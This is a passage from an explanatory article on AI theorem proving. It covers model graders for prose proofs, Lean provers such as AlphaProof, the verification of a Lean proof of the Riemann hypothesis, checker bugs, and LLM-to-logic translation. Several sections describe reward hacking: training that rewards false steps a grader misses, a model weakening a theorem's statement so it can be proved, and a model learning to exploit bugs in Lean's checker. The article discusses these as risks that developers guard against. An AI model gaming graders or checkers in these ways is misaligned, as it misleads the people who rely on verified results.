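Newer graders are much better, at least at deciding whether a proof is correct. Dekoninck and colleagues tested several on 292 proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3%, about as often as two people agree with each other. GPT-4.1 agreed on 61.4%, which is worse than rejecting every proof. Models still had trouble with their own mistakes. o3 correctly judged 77% of its own proofs and 85–88% of those by three other models.

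A grader can be 90% accurate and still be wrong about many of the proofs it accepts if few of the proofs it reads are correct, which is more likely with harder problems. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones. If half of the proofs it reads are correct, then 90% of those it accepts are correct. But if only 100 out of 1,000 are correct, it accepts 90 correct proofs and 90 incorrect ones, so half of the accepted proofs are wrong.

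Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models as graders on their set of solutions with planted errors, and none matched the agreement between the two human experts. They then had a model write a defence of each mark from 0 to 7 and repeatedly judge how fair these defences were, with more attempts on the promising marks. This cut the grading error by 14% compared with the best earlier method.

Researchers nevertheless rely increasingly on model graders, because there are too few experts to read every proof. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) provides ProofBench, a set of model-written solutions to 145 competition problems with expert marks, so that others can test graders against those marks. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a model trained on expert judgements to mark university-level proofs. Developers can also use such a grader to reward a model during training.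 Training would then reward any false step that the grader tends to miss, much as training Vampire's network would reward a false proof produced by a faulty rule.

### Asking several times

When a problem has a numerical answer, a program can run a model many times and take the most common answer. Proofs can't be compared this way, but one alternative is to generate several and let a grader choose. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and then compare them in pairs, as in a tournament. The share of correct proofs rose from 26% for a single attempt to 47% for the tournament winners. Marking each proof separately and choosing one with a good mark reached 36%. More than half of the winners were still wrong, although for some problems all eight proofs may have been wrong.

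The other way is to run the grader several times and take the majority verdict. If GPT-5's errors were independent between runs, a majority of five verdicts would be right 99% of the time. The measured figure was 90.8%, barely higher than for a single verdict. Errors in the human labels probably explain only about half of the gap, since a perfect grader would still agree with about 95% of the labels. The rest is probably because the runs tend to make the same mistakes. Petrov and colleagues found a similar pattern in proof writing, where a model often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. Agreement between runs of one model is therefore much weaker evidence that a proof is correct than agreement between people who checked it separately.

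### Finding proofs and knowing that they are right

There is a strong case for prose proofs, because prose covers all of mathematics and the problem doesn't have to be translated into clauses or another formal language. The third First Proof batch ranged from topology to statistics, and a single system solved nine problems out of ten. A prose proof can also explain why a theorem is true, which a list of several hundred clauses rarely does, but models don't yet explain this well. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative marks for exposition. Defenders of prose can also point out that mathematicians have always relied on prose and referees, and have tolerated some errors. Leech and colleagues describe repairs to new proofs as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

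One objection to judging these models by success rate is that it describes performance over many problems, while a reader usually wants to know whether one particular proof is correct. If nine proofs out of ten are correct, someone still has to find the incorrect one. A resolution prover may solve far fewer problems, but when it fails, it runs out of time or reports that it found no proof, whereas a language model may produce an incorrect proof that looks finished.

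Length makes this worse, because one false step can ruin a whole proof. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 90% of 100-step proofs would be correct, but only about 37% of 1,000-step proofs. The reader therefore can't check a sample of the steps and trust the rest.

Proofs now also cost more to check than to write. GPT-6 Astra wrote its ten First Proof solutions for $36. Thirty experts then met for two days to referee at most 50 solutions from all five systems, which is more than one expert-day per solution. At that rate, refereeing the 722 papers that OpenAI released, one of which is 199 pages long, would take nearly 900 expert-days.

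OpenAI withdrew three of those papers within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that had needed repairs by October 10, four days after the release. They also report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, which a program can check, while a person had to read the prose to check the rest.

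## Language models that write proofs for Lean to check

A language model can write its proof in the language of a proof assistant rather than in prose, so that a program, not a referee, checks every step. Lean is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite.

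### Writing, checking and revising

Most systems repeat the same cycle:

1. A person or a program states the theorem in Lean.
2. The model writes a proof, or part of one.
3. Lean runs it and either accepts it or returns an error message, which shows the line that failed and the goal that remained.
4. The model reads the message and tries again.
5. Developers train the model on the accepted proofs, so that similar ones become more probable.

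The false argument from the previous section, that every symmetric and transitive relation is reflexive, looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem related_to_self {α : Type} (R : α → α → Prop)
    (hs : ∀ x y, R x y → R y x)
    (ht : ∀ x y z, R x y → R y z → R x z) :
    ∀ x, R x x := by
  intro x
  obtain ⟨y, h⟩ : ∃ y, R x y := by assumption
  exact ht x y x h (hs x y h)
```

Here `hs` and `ht` are the assumptions of symmetry and transitivity, and the `obtain` line is the step "take y with R(x, y)". Lean requires a proof that such a y exists, and `by assumption` makes it look for one among the known facts. Lean finds none, so it reports an error and shows the unproved goal, `∃ y, R x y`.

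Any other proof of this goal that the model tries will also fail, because the theorem is false. Lean would accept a proof if the model added the assumption `(hn : ∀ x, ∃ y, R x y)` to the theorem and took y from it. If a model may edit the statement, training can reward it for making the problem easier. Developers therefore set the statement in advance and check that the model has not changed it.

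When the statement to be proved is fixed, Lean gives a better training signal than a program that only compares final answers, because Lean rejects any proof that contains an invalid step. Comparing only final answers can reward false steps, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

### Whole proofs and single tactics

Systems differ in how much the model writes before Lean checks it. Some models write a whole proof before submitting it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to a system called Baldur. Other models choose one tactic at a time. A tactic is a command, such as "use induction on n", that runs a small program to build part of the proof.

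A rough calculation shows why early checks help. Suppose a proof needs 50 tactics and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If Lean checks only whole proofs, about one attempt in 194 succeeds, so the model writes about 9,700 tactics on average to get a correct proof. If Lean checks each tactic immediately and the model retries only the one that failed, it writes about 56.

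In practice the difference is much smaller. Lean can check that a tactic ran without error, but not whether it brought the proof closer to completion. A model that writes whole proofs also gets error messages, so it can repair the line that failed and keep the rest.

### AlphaProof's search

AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, chooses tactics one at a time. Its neural network takes the current state of the proof, which lists the known facts and remaining goals, and generates several tactics to try. It also estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. The design comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by searching through possible moves and training on the results.

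Suppose the theorem is that for every n there is a larger prime. A proof could start with these tactics:

| Tactic | Goals afterwards |
|---|---|
| `intro n` | Find a prime larger than n |
| `let p := minFac (n! + 1)` | The same, with p now the smallest prime factor of n! + 1 |
| `refine ⟨p, ?_, ?_⟩` | Show that n < p, and show that p is prime |

The first goal holds because if p were at most n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and so would divide 1, which no prime does. The second goal follows from a theorem in Mathlib.

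AlphaProof keeps the states it has reached in a tree, with a branch for every tactic it has tried. Only one tactic has to succeed for each goal, but if that tactic splits the goal into parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them.

Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal, only the part with the longest proof counts. If the two goals in the last row need seven tactics and three, the score from just before the split is −8, whereas counting every tactic would give −11. This encourages the network to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

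### How tactic search differs from clause selection

In both AlphaProof and guided Vampire, a network guides the search, fixed rules determine which steps are valid, and the network learns from successful searches. Training also shortens both searches. The final version of AlphaProof solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search steps, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more steps.

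But Vampire's network only ranks clauses that the inference rules have already produced, while AlphaProof's network writes its own tactics. Lean rejects the invalid ones. Others introduce terms that appear nowhere in the theorem, such as the number p above. A resolution prover gets its terms by unification, so it would form the smallest prime factor of n! + 1 only if some chain of inferences led to it.

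AlphaProof can also propose a lemma with the tactic `have`. The lemma becomes an additional goal that AlphaProof must prove to complete the proof. A clause that a network guesses for a resolution prover must also be proved.

A valid tactic can also lead to a dead end. In the example, the model could propose n + 1 as the prime. Lean would accept this tactic, but the remaining goal, that n + 1 is prime, is false for n = 3. AlphaProof then has to go back and try another branch. A resolution prover never has to go back, because activating a useless clause leaves the others available. If its search is fair, it will eventually find any refutation that exists, whereas AlphaProof depends on its network to write the tactics that the proof needs.

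AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, about 12,000 times as many as the one Chvalovský and colleagues trained for Vampire. It is too slow to score millions of clauses but fast enough to evaluate a few hundred or thousand proof states.

### How AlphaProof learned

The network first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then to imitate about 300,000 tactics from the human-written proofs in Mathlib.

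The main training needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language, often in several versions, which produced around 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because a wrong translation is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof can learn from proving or disproving it. The main training took 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to about 20 days on 4,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

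AlphaProof also trains while solving the hardest problems. A language model writes many variants of each problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof trains on these before returning to the original.

The table shows the share of problems solved in three sets of competition problems written in Lean. miniF2F contains school competition problems, and the Putnam problems are from even-numbered years since 1990.

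| System | Computation per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | – | 80.7% | – | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | – | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, with practice on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Kimina and DeepSeek-Prover mix explanations in ordinary language with Lean code. The table doesn't show that choosing single tactics is the better design, because the systems also differ in training and computation used, and AlphaProof was tested on corrected miniF2F problems.

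At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days for each. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

People translated these problems into Lean by hand. Some problems, such as "find all functions with this property", required an answer as well as a proof, and a Lean theorem has to include the answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers for these. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and then tried to prove the rest.

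### The provers of 2026

Newer systems can solve most of the problems in these competitions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam in Lean. AxiomProver proved all 12, as did Numina-Lean-Agent, whose code is public. Another system, Aristotle, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO.

The two designs have also started to merge. Seed-Prover's model is trained to call tools itself while it works. Aristotle combines a tree search with a part that reasons in ordinary language.

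Models now also translate long published proofs into Lean. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, recalls that formalizing the proof took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof.

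The line counts exaggerate the difference, because models write long proofs. Pruning cut an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions from 500,000 lines to 200,000. But even 200,000 lines is far more than a team could have written in the weeks the AI took.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The model had a human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to follow, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new and appeared only in Lean. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines.

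The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on one line in the complex plane, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The hardest is to prove that certain sums over primes stay below an upper limit throughout ranges of arbitrarily large numbers. A zero to the right of the critical line would push the sums over this limit, so there is none. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

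Alpöge published only a four-page note with the code. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) reports that a prose version drafted with Claude had passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Referees could not have checked a text that long in any reasonable time, so the proof's acceptance depended on Lean.

One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certification covered four points:

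- **The statement is right.** It is Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote a short file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
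- **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Compiling the code is not enough, because a Lean file can contain programs that run during compilation and could, in principle, interfere with the check. The volunteers therefore exported the proof to a file that holds only definitions, statements and the details of every proof step, with no code to run. Separate programs then checked this file, which is 61.6 gigabytes long (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The checker nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and the checker con-leche took just over three minutes on 64.

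Some checkers failed to finish at first. An older version of con-leche stopped because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof, but the newer version accepted the proof. The checker lean4lean reached its step limit in five files, then accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

### Axioms and placeholders

Lean can accept a proof that depends on an unproved assumption. Like Dedukti, Lean accepts a step marked `sorry` with only a warning. A file can also declare its own axioms, including false ones. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and any use of `sorry` appears in that list.

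Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran this test and others on the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians accept as ordinary reasoning. The first makes equivalent statements equal, the second allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third allows it to treat related objects as equal.

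Rubinstein also rechecked all 175,187 files with Lean's kernel and used nanoda to check the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. Neither check found an error. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, the main theorems include its generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

AlphaProof needs a similar safeguard during its search. A tactic can run without error and still use `sorry`, so AlphaProof's software rejects any tactic that uses it. The software fills goals that are still open with a private placeholder, which the network isn't meant to use. The kernel then checks the finished proof.

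### The 76,000-line version

Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the main theorems did not use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this would have removed only about 8% of the code, and that the reduced version never compiled. The main theorems used nearly all of the code, even though much of it was unnecessary.

Rewriting worked much better. On 25 November Luke Sernau, other Anthropic researchers and Claude released a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. They also released a more readable version, with explanations, of about 300,000 lines. The short version compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary computer with 12 processor cores, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful server.

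The new proof's five theorems have the same statements as before, and the proof was checked from scratch, so nobody had to compare it line by line with the old one to trust it. Rubinstein's run took five hours, and all six kernels that come with Lean accepted the short proof. The university's computers did not allow the usual sandbox, which isolates the code being checked from the rest of the machine, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT got the same result with a sandbox.

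### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem written as "aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and all n ≥ 3". This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

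A false statement like this is fairly harmless because nobody can prove it, but a statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous because its proof goes through, as with the relation theorem and its extra assumption. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could have concluded that Lean had checked its main result.

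Other errors come from the way Lean handles undefined values. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one even where mathematicians would leave it undefined. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, for example. Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis therefore has this form:

> For every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, if s ≠ 1 and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

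The condition s ≠ 1 prevents the assigned value from affecting the theorem. Since n can be 0, the other condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. Loeffler and Stoll published this work on the zeta function in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof, so the statement wasn't written to suit the proof.

The same approach would fail for a further generalization, the extended Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib defines the functions involved by an infinite sum, and Lean gives that sum the value 0 wherever it does not converge. Each such point then counts as a zero, and most are not on the line. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of open problems in Lean, therefore leaves this hypothesis out.

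Statements become harder to check when they depend on many new definitions. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had checked them all. He thinks the proof's success is by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. Wrong definitions would probably have made the theorem false and so unprovable. This argument is weaker than a review of the definitions, because some mistakes could make a theorem easier to prove.

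### Exploiting the checker

A model rewarded for every accepted proof could learn to find and exploit bugs in the checker, for the same reason that a prover's network could learn to use a faulty rule. Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed that such exploits are possible. But Joachim Breitner, the developer of con-leche, had not yet seen a model try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, and his *Riemann con leche* (2026) dismisses reports to the contrary as publicity stunts.

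Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in the function that extracts part of a text, which mishandled extremely large positions. The security company Trail of Bits exploited the bug to make Lean display a check mark next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company had found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

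The bug was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version that volunteers used to compile the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This is a good reason to rely on the exported file, because programs such as nanoda, which is written in another programming language, could check the proof without using the faulty function.

The kernel bug behind the Collatz disproof matters here too. According to Maier, some of the code for the Riemann hypothesis also skips Lean's ordinary checks, which leaves the kernel as the only protection. Acceptance by a single kernel would therefore have been weaker evidence than acceptance by several.

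Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he points out that nanoda had also accepted the Collatz disproof, and that he knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He prefers an older design in which only a small, protected part of the program can create theorems, so the program does not need to store its proofs. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

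There is now some evidence in favor of checking proofs with a second program. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes. It found several, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes turned up in a deliberate search, not in a proof that somebody had believed, but a second checker would have protected users from them. Stored proofs also let outsiders check the Riemann hypothesis with their own programs.

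Lean's developers have since made such checks much easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a command that exports a proof and rechecks it in a sandbox. A stricter setting runs four additional kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

Two of the additional kernels, con-leche and con-ron, are verified. Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision and proved that the kernel can't accept a contradiction, provided that the axioms of set theory are consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm and exploitable flaws in Lean's logic. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause an error, so con-ron is a translation of con-leche into Rust, a different programming language with its own compiler.

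Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the guarantee partly depends on the program it is meant to back up. The circularity is limited, because a false theorem would get through only if the official kernel had accepted a wrong proof about con-leche and con-leche also made a mistake on that theorem.

### Learning first and verifying afterwards

In *Certificates in AI*, Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2026) make a general case for letting a system learn first and verifying its results afterwards. The system supplies a certificate with each answer, which is evidence that a separate program can check, as a Lean proof is for a theorem. Users then need to trust only the checker, and the same checker works for every network. They don't need proof that the network itself is reliable, which is very difficult to give for a network with billions of parameters.

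The argument is strongest when answers are hard to find but easy to check. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis runs from 6 October to 16 November, but con-leche checked the exported proof in minutes.

If a model fails to prove a statement, the statement may be false, or the proof may be too hard to find. AlphaProof reduces this uncertainty by also trying to disprove statements, but even after 80,000 TPU-days it had neither proved nor disproved some of its training problems.

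Checking can also take a lot of computing power. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions a Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. The current method exports a whole project and checks it from scratch, which will not work at that scale. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on ways to check only what has changed.

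A certificate also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long but still reduced the theorem to thirteen unproved hypotheses. Lean had already checked the complete proof, but nobody could yet explain it from beginning to end.

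## Language models and resolution provers working together

A language model can suggest things that a resolution prover would be unlikely to find, and a resolution prover derives only what follows from its input. Several systems combine the two. A network can pick the lemmas that the prover starts from, translate an English question into formulas, or outline a proof and leave the small steps to the prover. How much harm a wrong suggestion does depends on whether anything checks it.

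### Choosing lemmas for a hammer

Users of proof assistants often reach a goal that looks obvious but depends on lemmas somewhere in a huge library. Hammers are tools made for such goals. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2026) presented LeanHammer, the first general-purpose hammer for Lean.

Its lemma selector is a small language model, with at most 82 million parameters, that reads text but does not write any. It turns the goal into a list of numbers and does the same for each available lemma, of which there are typically about 70,000. It then ranks the lemmas by their similarity to the goal, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower if they diverge. Training uses a formula much like the one Deepire uses for clauses:

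p(L) = exp(sim(G, L) / 0.05) / Σ exp(sim(G, M) / 0.05)

G is a goal and L is a lemma from its human-written proof. The sum runs over L and a sample of lemmas that the proof does not use. Training raises p(L). Because similarity is divided by 0.05, a lemma whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

LeanHammer gives the best 32 lemmas to Aesop, a search tool inside Lean that tries to apply them directly. It also translates the goal and the best 16 lemmas for Zipperposition, a superposition prover that can handle higher-order logic. If Zipperposition finds a proof, it reports which lemmas it used. Duper, a weaker prover inside Lean, then looks for its own proof using only those lemmas, and Lean checks the result.

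The extended version of *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) gives the example of a theorem about greatest common divisors. The theorem is that, for whole numbers, gcd(x, y) equals y, apart from a possible change of sign, exactly when y divides x. Aesop splits this into two directions. Zipperposition proves the first using the lemmas ranked 1st and 6th, and Duper rebuilds the proof. The second direction needs the lemma ranked 18th, which Zipperposition was not given. Aesop applies that lemma directly, which leaves two easy goals.

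Zhu and colleagues tested LeanHammer on 500 Mathlib theorems that they had kept out of the training data. The table counts a theorem as proved if any of four configurations proved it.

| Source of the lemmas | Share of needed lemmas in the top 32 | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| No lemmas | 0% | 16.9% |
| MePo, a hand-written method from Sledgehammer | 42.1% | 27.5% |
| The largest network | 72.7% | 33.3% |
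| The network or MePo, in separate runs | – | 37.6% |
| The human proof | – | 43.0% |

The default configuration alone proved 30.1% of the theorems with the network's lemmas, taking 6.6 seconds per theorem on average. On theorems from six projects outside Mathlib, it proved 20.7% with the network's lemmas, 14.9% without lemmas, and 26.1% with the lemmas from the human proofs.

The researchers also trained a medium-sized network without parts of the training method. When they left out the sampled lemmas that no proof in the training batch used, the share of needed lemmas that the network ranked in its top 32 fell from 71.9% to 59.5%. The share of theorems proved by the default configuration fell only from 34.6% to 33.0%, or about eight theorems. Simpler data extraction, which among other things missed some lemmas that Lean's automation uses, had a similar effect on the share of theorems proved.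 Differences this small could partly be chance, so these tests are better evidence about finding lemmas than about proving theorems.

Even with perfect lemmas, LeanHammer would fail to prove more than half of the theorems. Nearly all the theorems it does prove have human proofs of one or two lines, so it is mainly useful for filling small gaps.

### What a wrong choice of lemmas costs

Every lemma the selector can choose is already a theorem in Lean. If the selector picks a theorem about continuous functions for a goal about divisors, the prover may waste time on it, but the extra theorem cannot make a false goal provable. If the selector misses a lemma that the proof needs, the prover may fail.

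The translation for Zipperposition, or Zipperposition itself, could also contain a mistake. Such a mistake can't make Lean accept a false theorem, because Duper has to find a proof of the original goal.

This rebuilding rarely fails. In a test of the route through Zipperposition alone, with lemmas from the largest network, the 500 attempts ended as follows:

| Outcome | Share of theorems |
|---|---|
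| LeanHammer could not translate the problem | 26.7% |
| Zipperposition found no proof | 50.4% |
| Duper could not rebuild the proof | 1.2% |
| Another error occurred | 0.4% |
| Lean accepted the proof | 21.3% |

Duper failed on about 5% of the proofs that Zipperposition found. Translation caused a far larger loss. Lean's logic is richer than Zipperposition's, and the current translation cannot convert some Lean goals into Zipperposition's logic.

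Duper has to search again because LeanHammer passes it only the names of the lemmas. Bodingbauer and colleagues developed a method that instead replays Vampire's proofs in Lean step by step. They describe it as a first step towards using Vampire as a hammer for Lean.

### From English to logic

A resolution prover can also answer questions written in English if a language model first translates them into logic. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to translate the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, then passed the formulas to Prover9. The answer was "true" if the conclusion followed, "false" if its negation followed, and "uncertain" otherwise. LINC made ten translations of each problem and took the most common answer.

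On 182 human-written problems from FOLIO, the prover helped the weaker models. StarCoder+ answered 56.0% correctly with Prover9 and 41.8% with the best method without it. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 62.6% and 54.9%. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% when it reasoned in words, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The prover helped much more on ProofWriter, a collection of computer-generated problems with short sentences and many premises. GPT-4 reached 98.3% accuracy with Prover9, about 26 points more than when it reasoned in words. As the required proofs got longer, its accuracy fell without the prover but stayed close to 100% with it.

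In another test, the models wrote the formulas but worked out the answers themselves. They did no better than when they answered directly, so LINC's gains came from the prover and not from restating the problem in logic.

All three kinds of failure that Olausson and colleagues describe for LINC arise in translation:

- **Missing background knowledge.** One problem says that people gain knowledge by reading books and that Harry read *Walden*. The model never stated that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not conclude that he gained knowledge.
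- **A poor choice of predicates.** The model described one man with the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician, from which nobody can derive that he was German.
- **Invalid formulas.** In GPT-4's case, 13% of the translations contained syntax errors, for example because a symbol had one argument in one place and two in another.

The first two failures lose information, which has the same effect as leaving out a lemma. LINC with GPT-4 therefore answered "uncertain" to 57% of the FOLIO problems, compared with 41% for GPT-4 reasoning in words. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, versus 81% for reasoning in words.

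### A valid proof of the wrong conclusion

A translation that changes the meaning of a premise is more dangerous than one that loses information. Suppose the premises are "Only members may vote" and "Ada is a member", and the question is whether Ada may vote. The right answer is "uncertain", because there may be other conditions, such as a minimum age. A model could easily mistake the first premise for "All members may vote":

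| Sentence | Correct clause | Faulty clause |
|---|---|---|
| Only members may vote | ¬Vote(x) ∨ Member(x) | ¬Member(x) ∨ Vote(x) |
| Ada is a member | Member(ada) | Member(ada) |
| Ada may not vote (negated conclusion) | ¬Vote(ada) | ¬Vote(ada) |

The prover derives Vote(ada) from the faulty clauses in one step and the empty clause in the next, so it reports that Ada may vote. Both steps are valid, and Lean or Dedukti would accept them.

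The correct clauses contain no opposite literals, because Vote occurs only negated and Member only unnegated. The prover can derive nothing and stops after three activations. If it tests the opposite conclusion by replacing ¬Vote(ada) with Vote(ada), it derives only Member(ada), which it already has. Neither the conclusion nor its opposite follows, so the result is "uncertain".

A hammer avoids this danger because its user has already stated the goal in the proof assistant, and the rebuilt proof has to prove that statement. An English sentence has no formal version to check against. Misstated theorems in Lean raise the same problem.

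### Checking the translation

Many systems return a solver's error message to the model and ask for a correction. This works for formulas that do not run, but it does not catch the faulty voting rule, which runs without an error. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) therefore reports both the share of translations that run and the accuracy among those that do.

Counting right answers is not a reliable test either. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that wrong formulas can still lead to the right answer. In the voting example, a translation that left out the first premise would also give "uncertain".

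The reference translations have errors too. The same group, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), checked 275 entries of FOLIO and reported in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* that 42.5% had an incorrect formula. They also corrected 8.4% of the answers. After the corrections, measured translation accuracy rose from 50.9% to 74.2% for Gemma 4 31B and from 48.4% to 61.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Earlier studies that compared models' formulas with FOLIO's therefore made the models look worse than they were. Olausson and colleagues had already removed 22 of the 204 problems they considered because they contained errors.

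A prover can help test translations. Suo and Emami (2026), in *Quizzing the Translation*, start from a correct formula and generate some statements that a translation must imply and others that it must not. For the voting rule, "if Ada is a member, she may vote" must not follow, so the faulty clause fails the test. Because the method needs a correct formula, it is suitable for comparing translators but not for checking the answer to a new question.

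*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks translations without a reference formula. Its program uses a hand-built grammar of English to find a sentence's possible readings. "Every student read a book", for example, can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book. The solver Z3 then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of the readings. If the program cannot analyse the sentence fully, it gives no verdict.

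Clark and Katz passed translations by three small models to a simple program that applies if-then rules, rather than to a resolution prover. The table compares using the first translation that runs with using only translations that passed the check. The shares of wrong and missing answers follow from their published rates.

| Problems | Translations used | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
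| ProofWriter | First that runs | 76.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% |
| ProofWriter | Checked only | 25.5% | 0% | 74.5% |
| RuleTaker | First that runs | 85.3% | 11.2% | 3.5% |
| RuleTaker | Checked only | 70.2% | 0% | 29.8% |

On a third collection, PrOntoQA, only 1.4% of the answers given were wrong without the check, and none were wrong with it. Translation therefore probably caused nearly all of the wrong answers, though the checked problems may also have been easier. The drawback was that a single unchecked premise left the whole problem unanswered.

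The check also has a gap, since it accepted "some A is not P" as meaning "no A is P". The grammar allows this reading, but speakers would hardly ever intend it. All these collections use simple, artificial English, which the grammar can analyse far more easily than a contract or a newspaper article.

Asking a language model to judge the translations worked much less well. On a set of longer sentences, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the faulty ones. Newer and larger models would probably do better.

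### When a solver does not help

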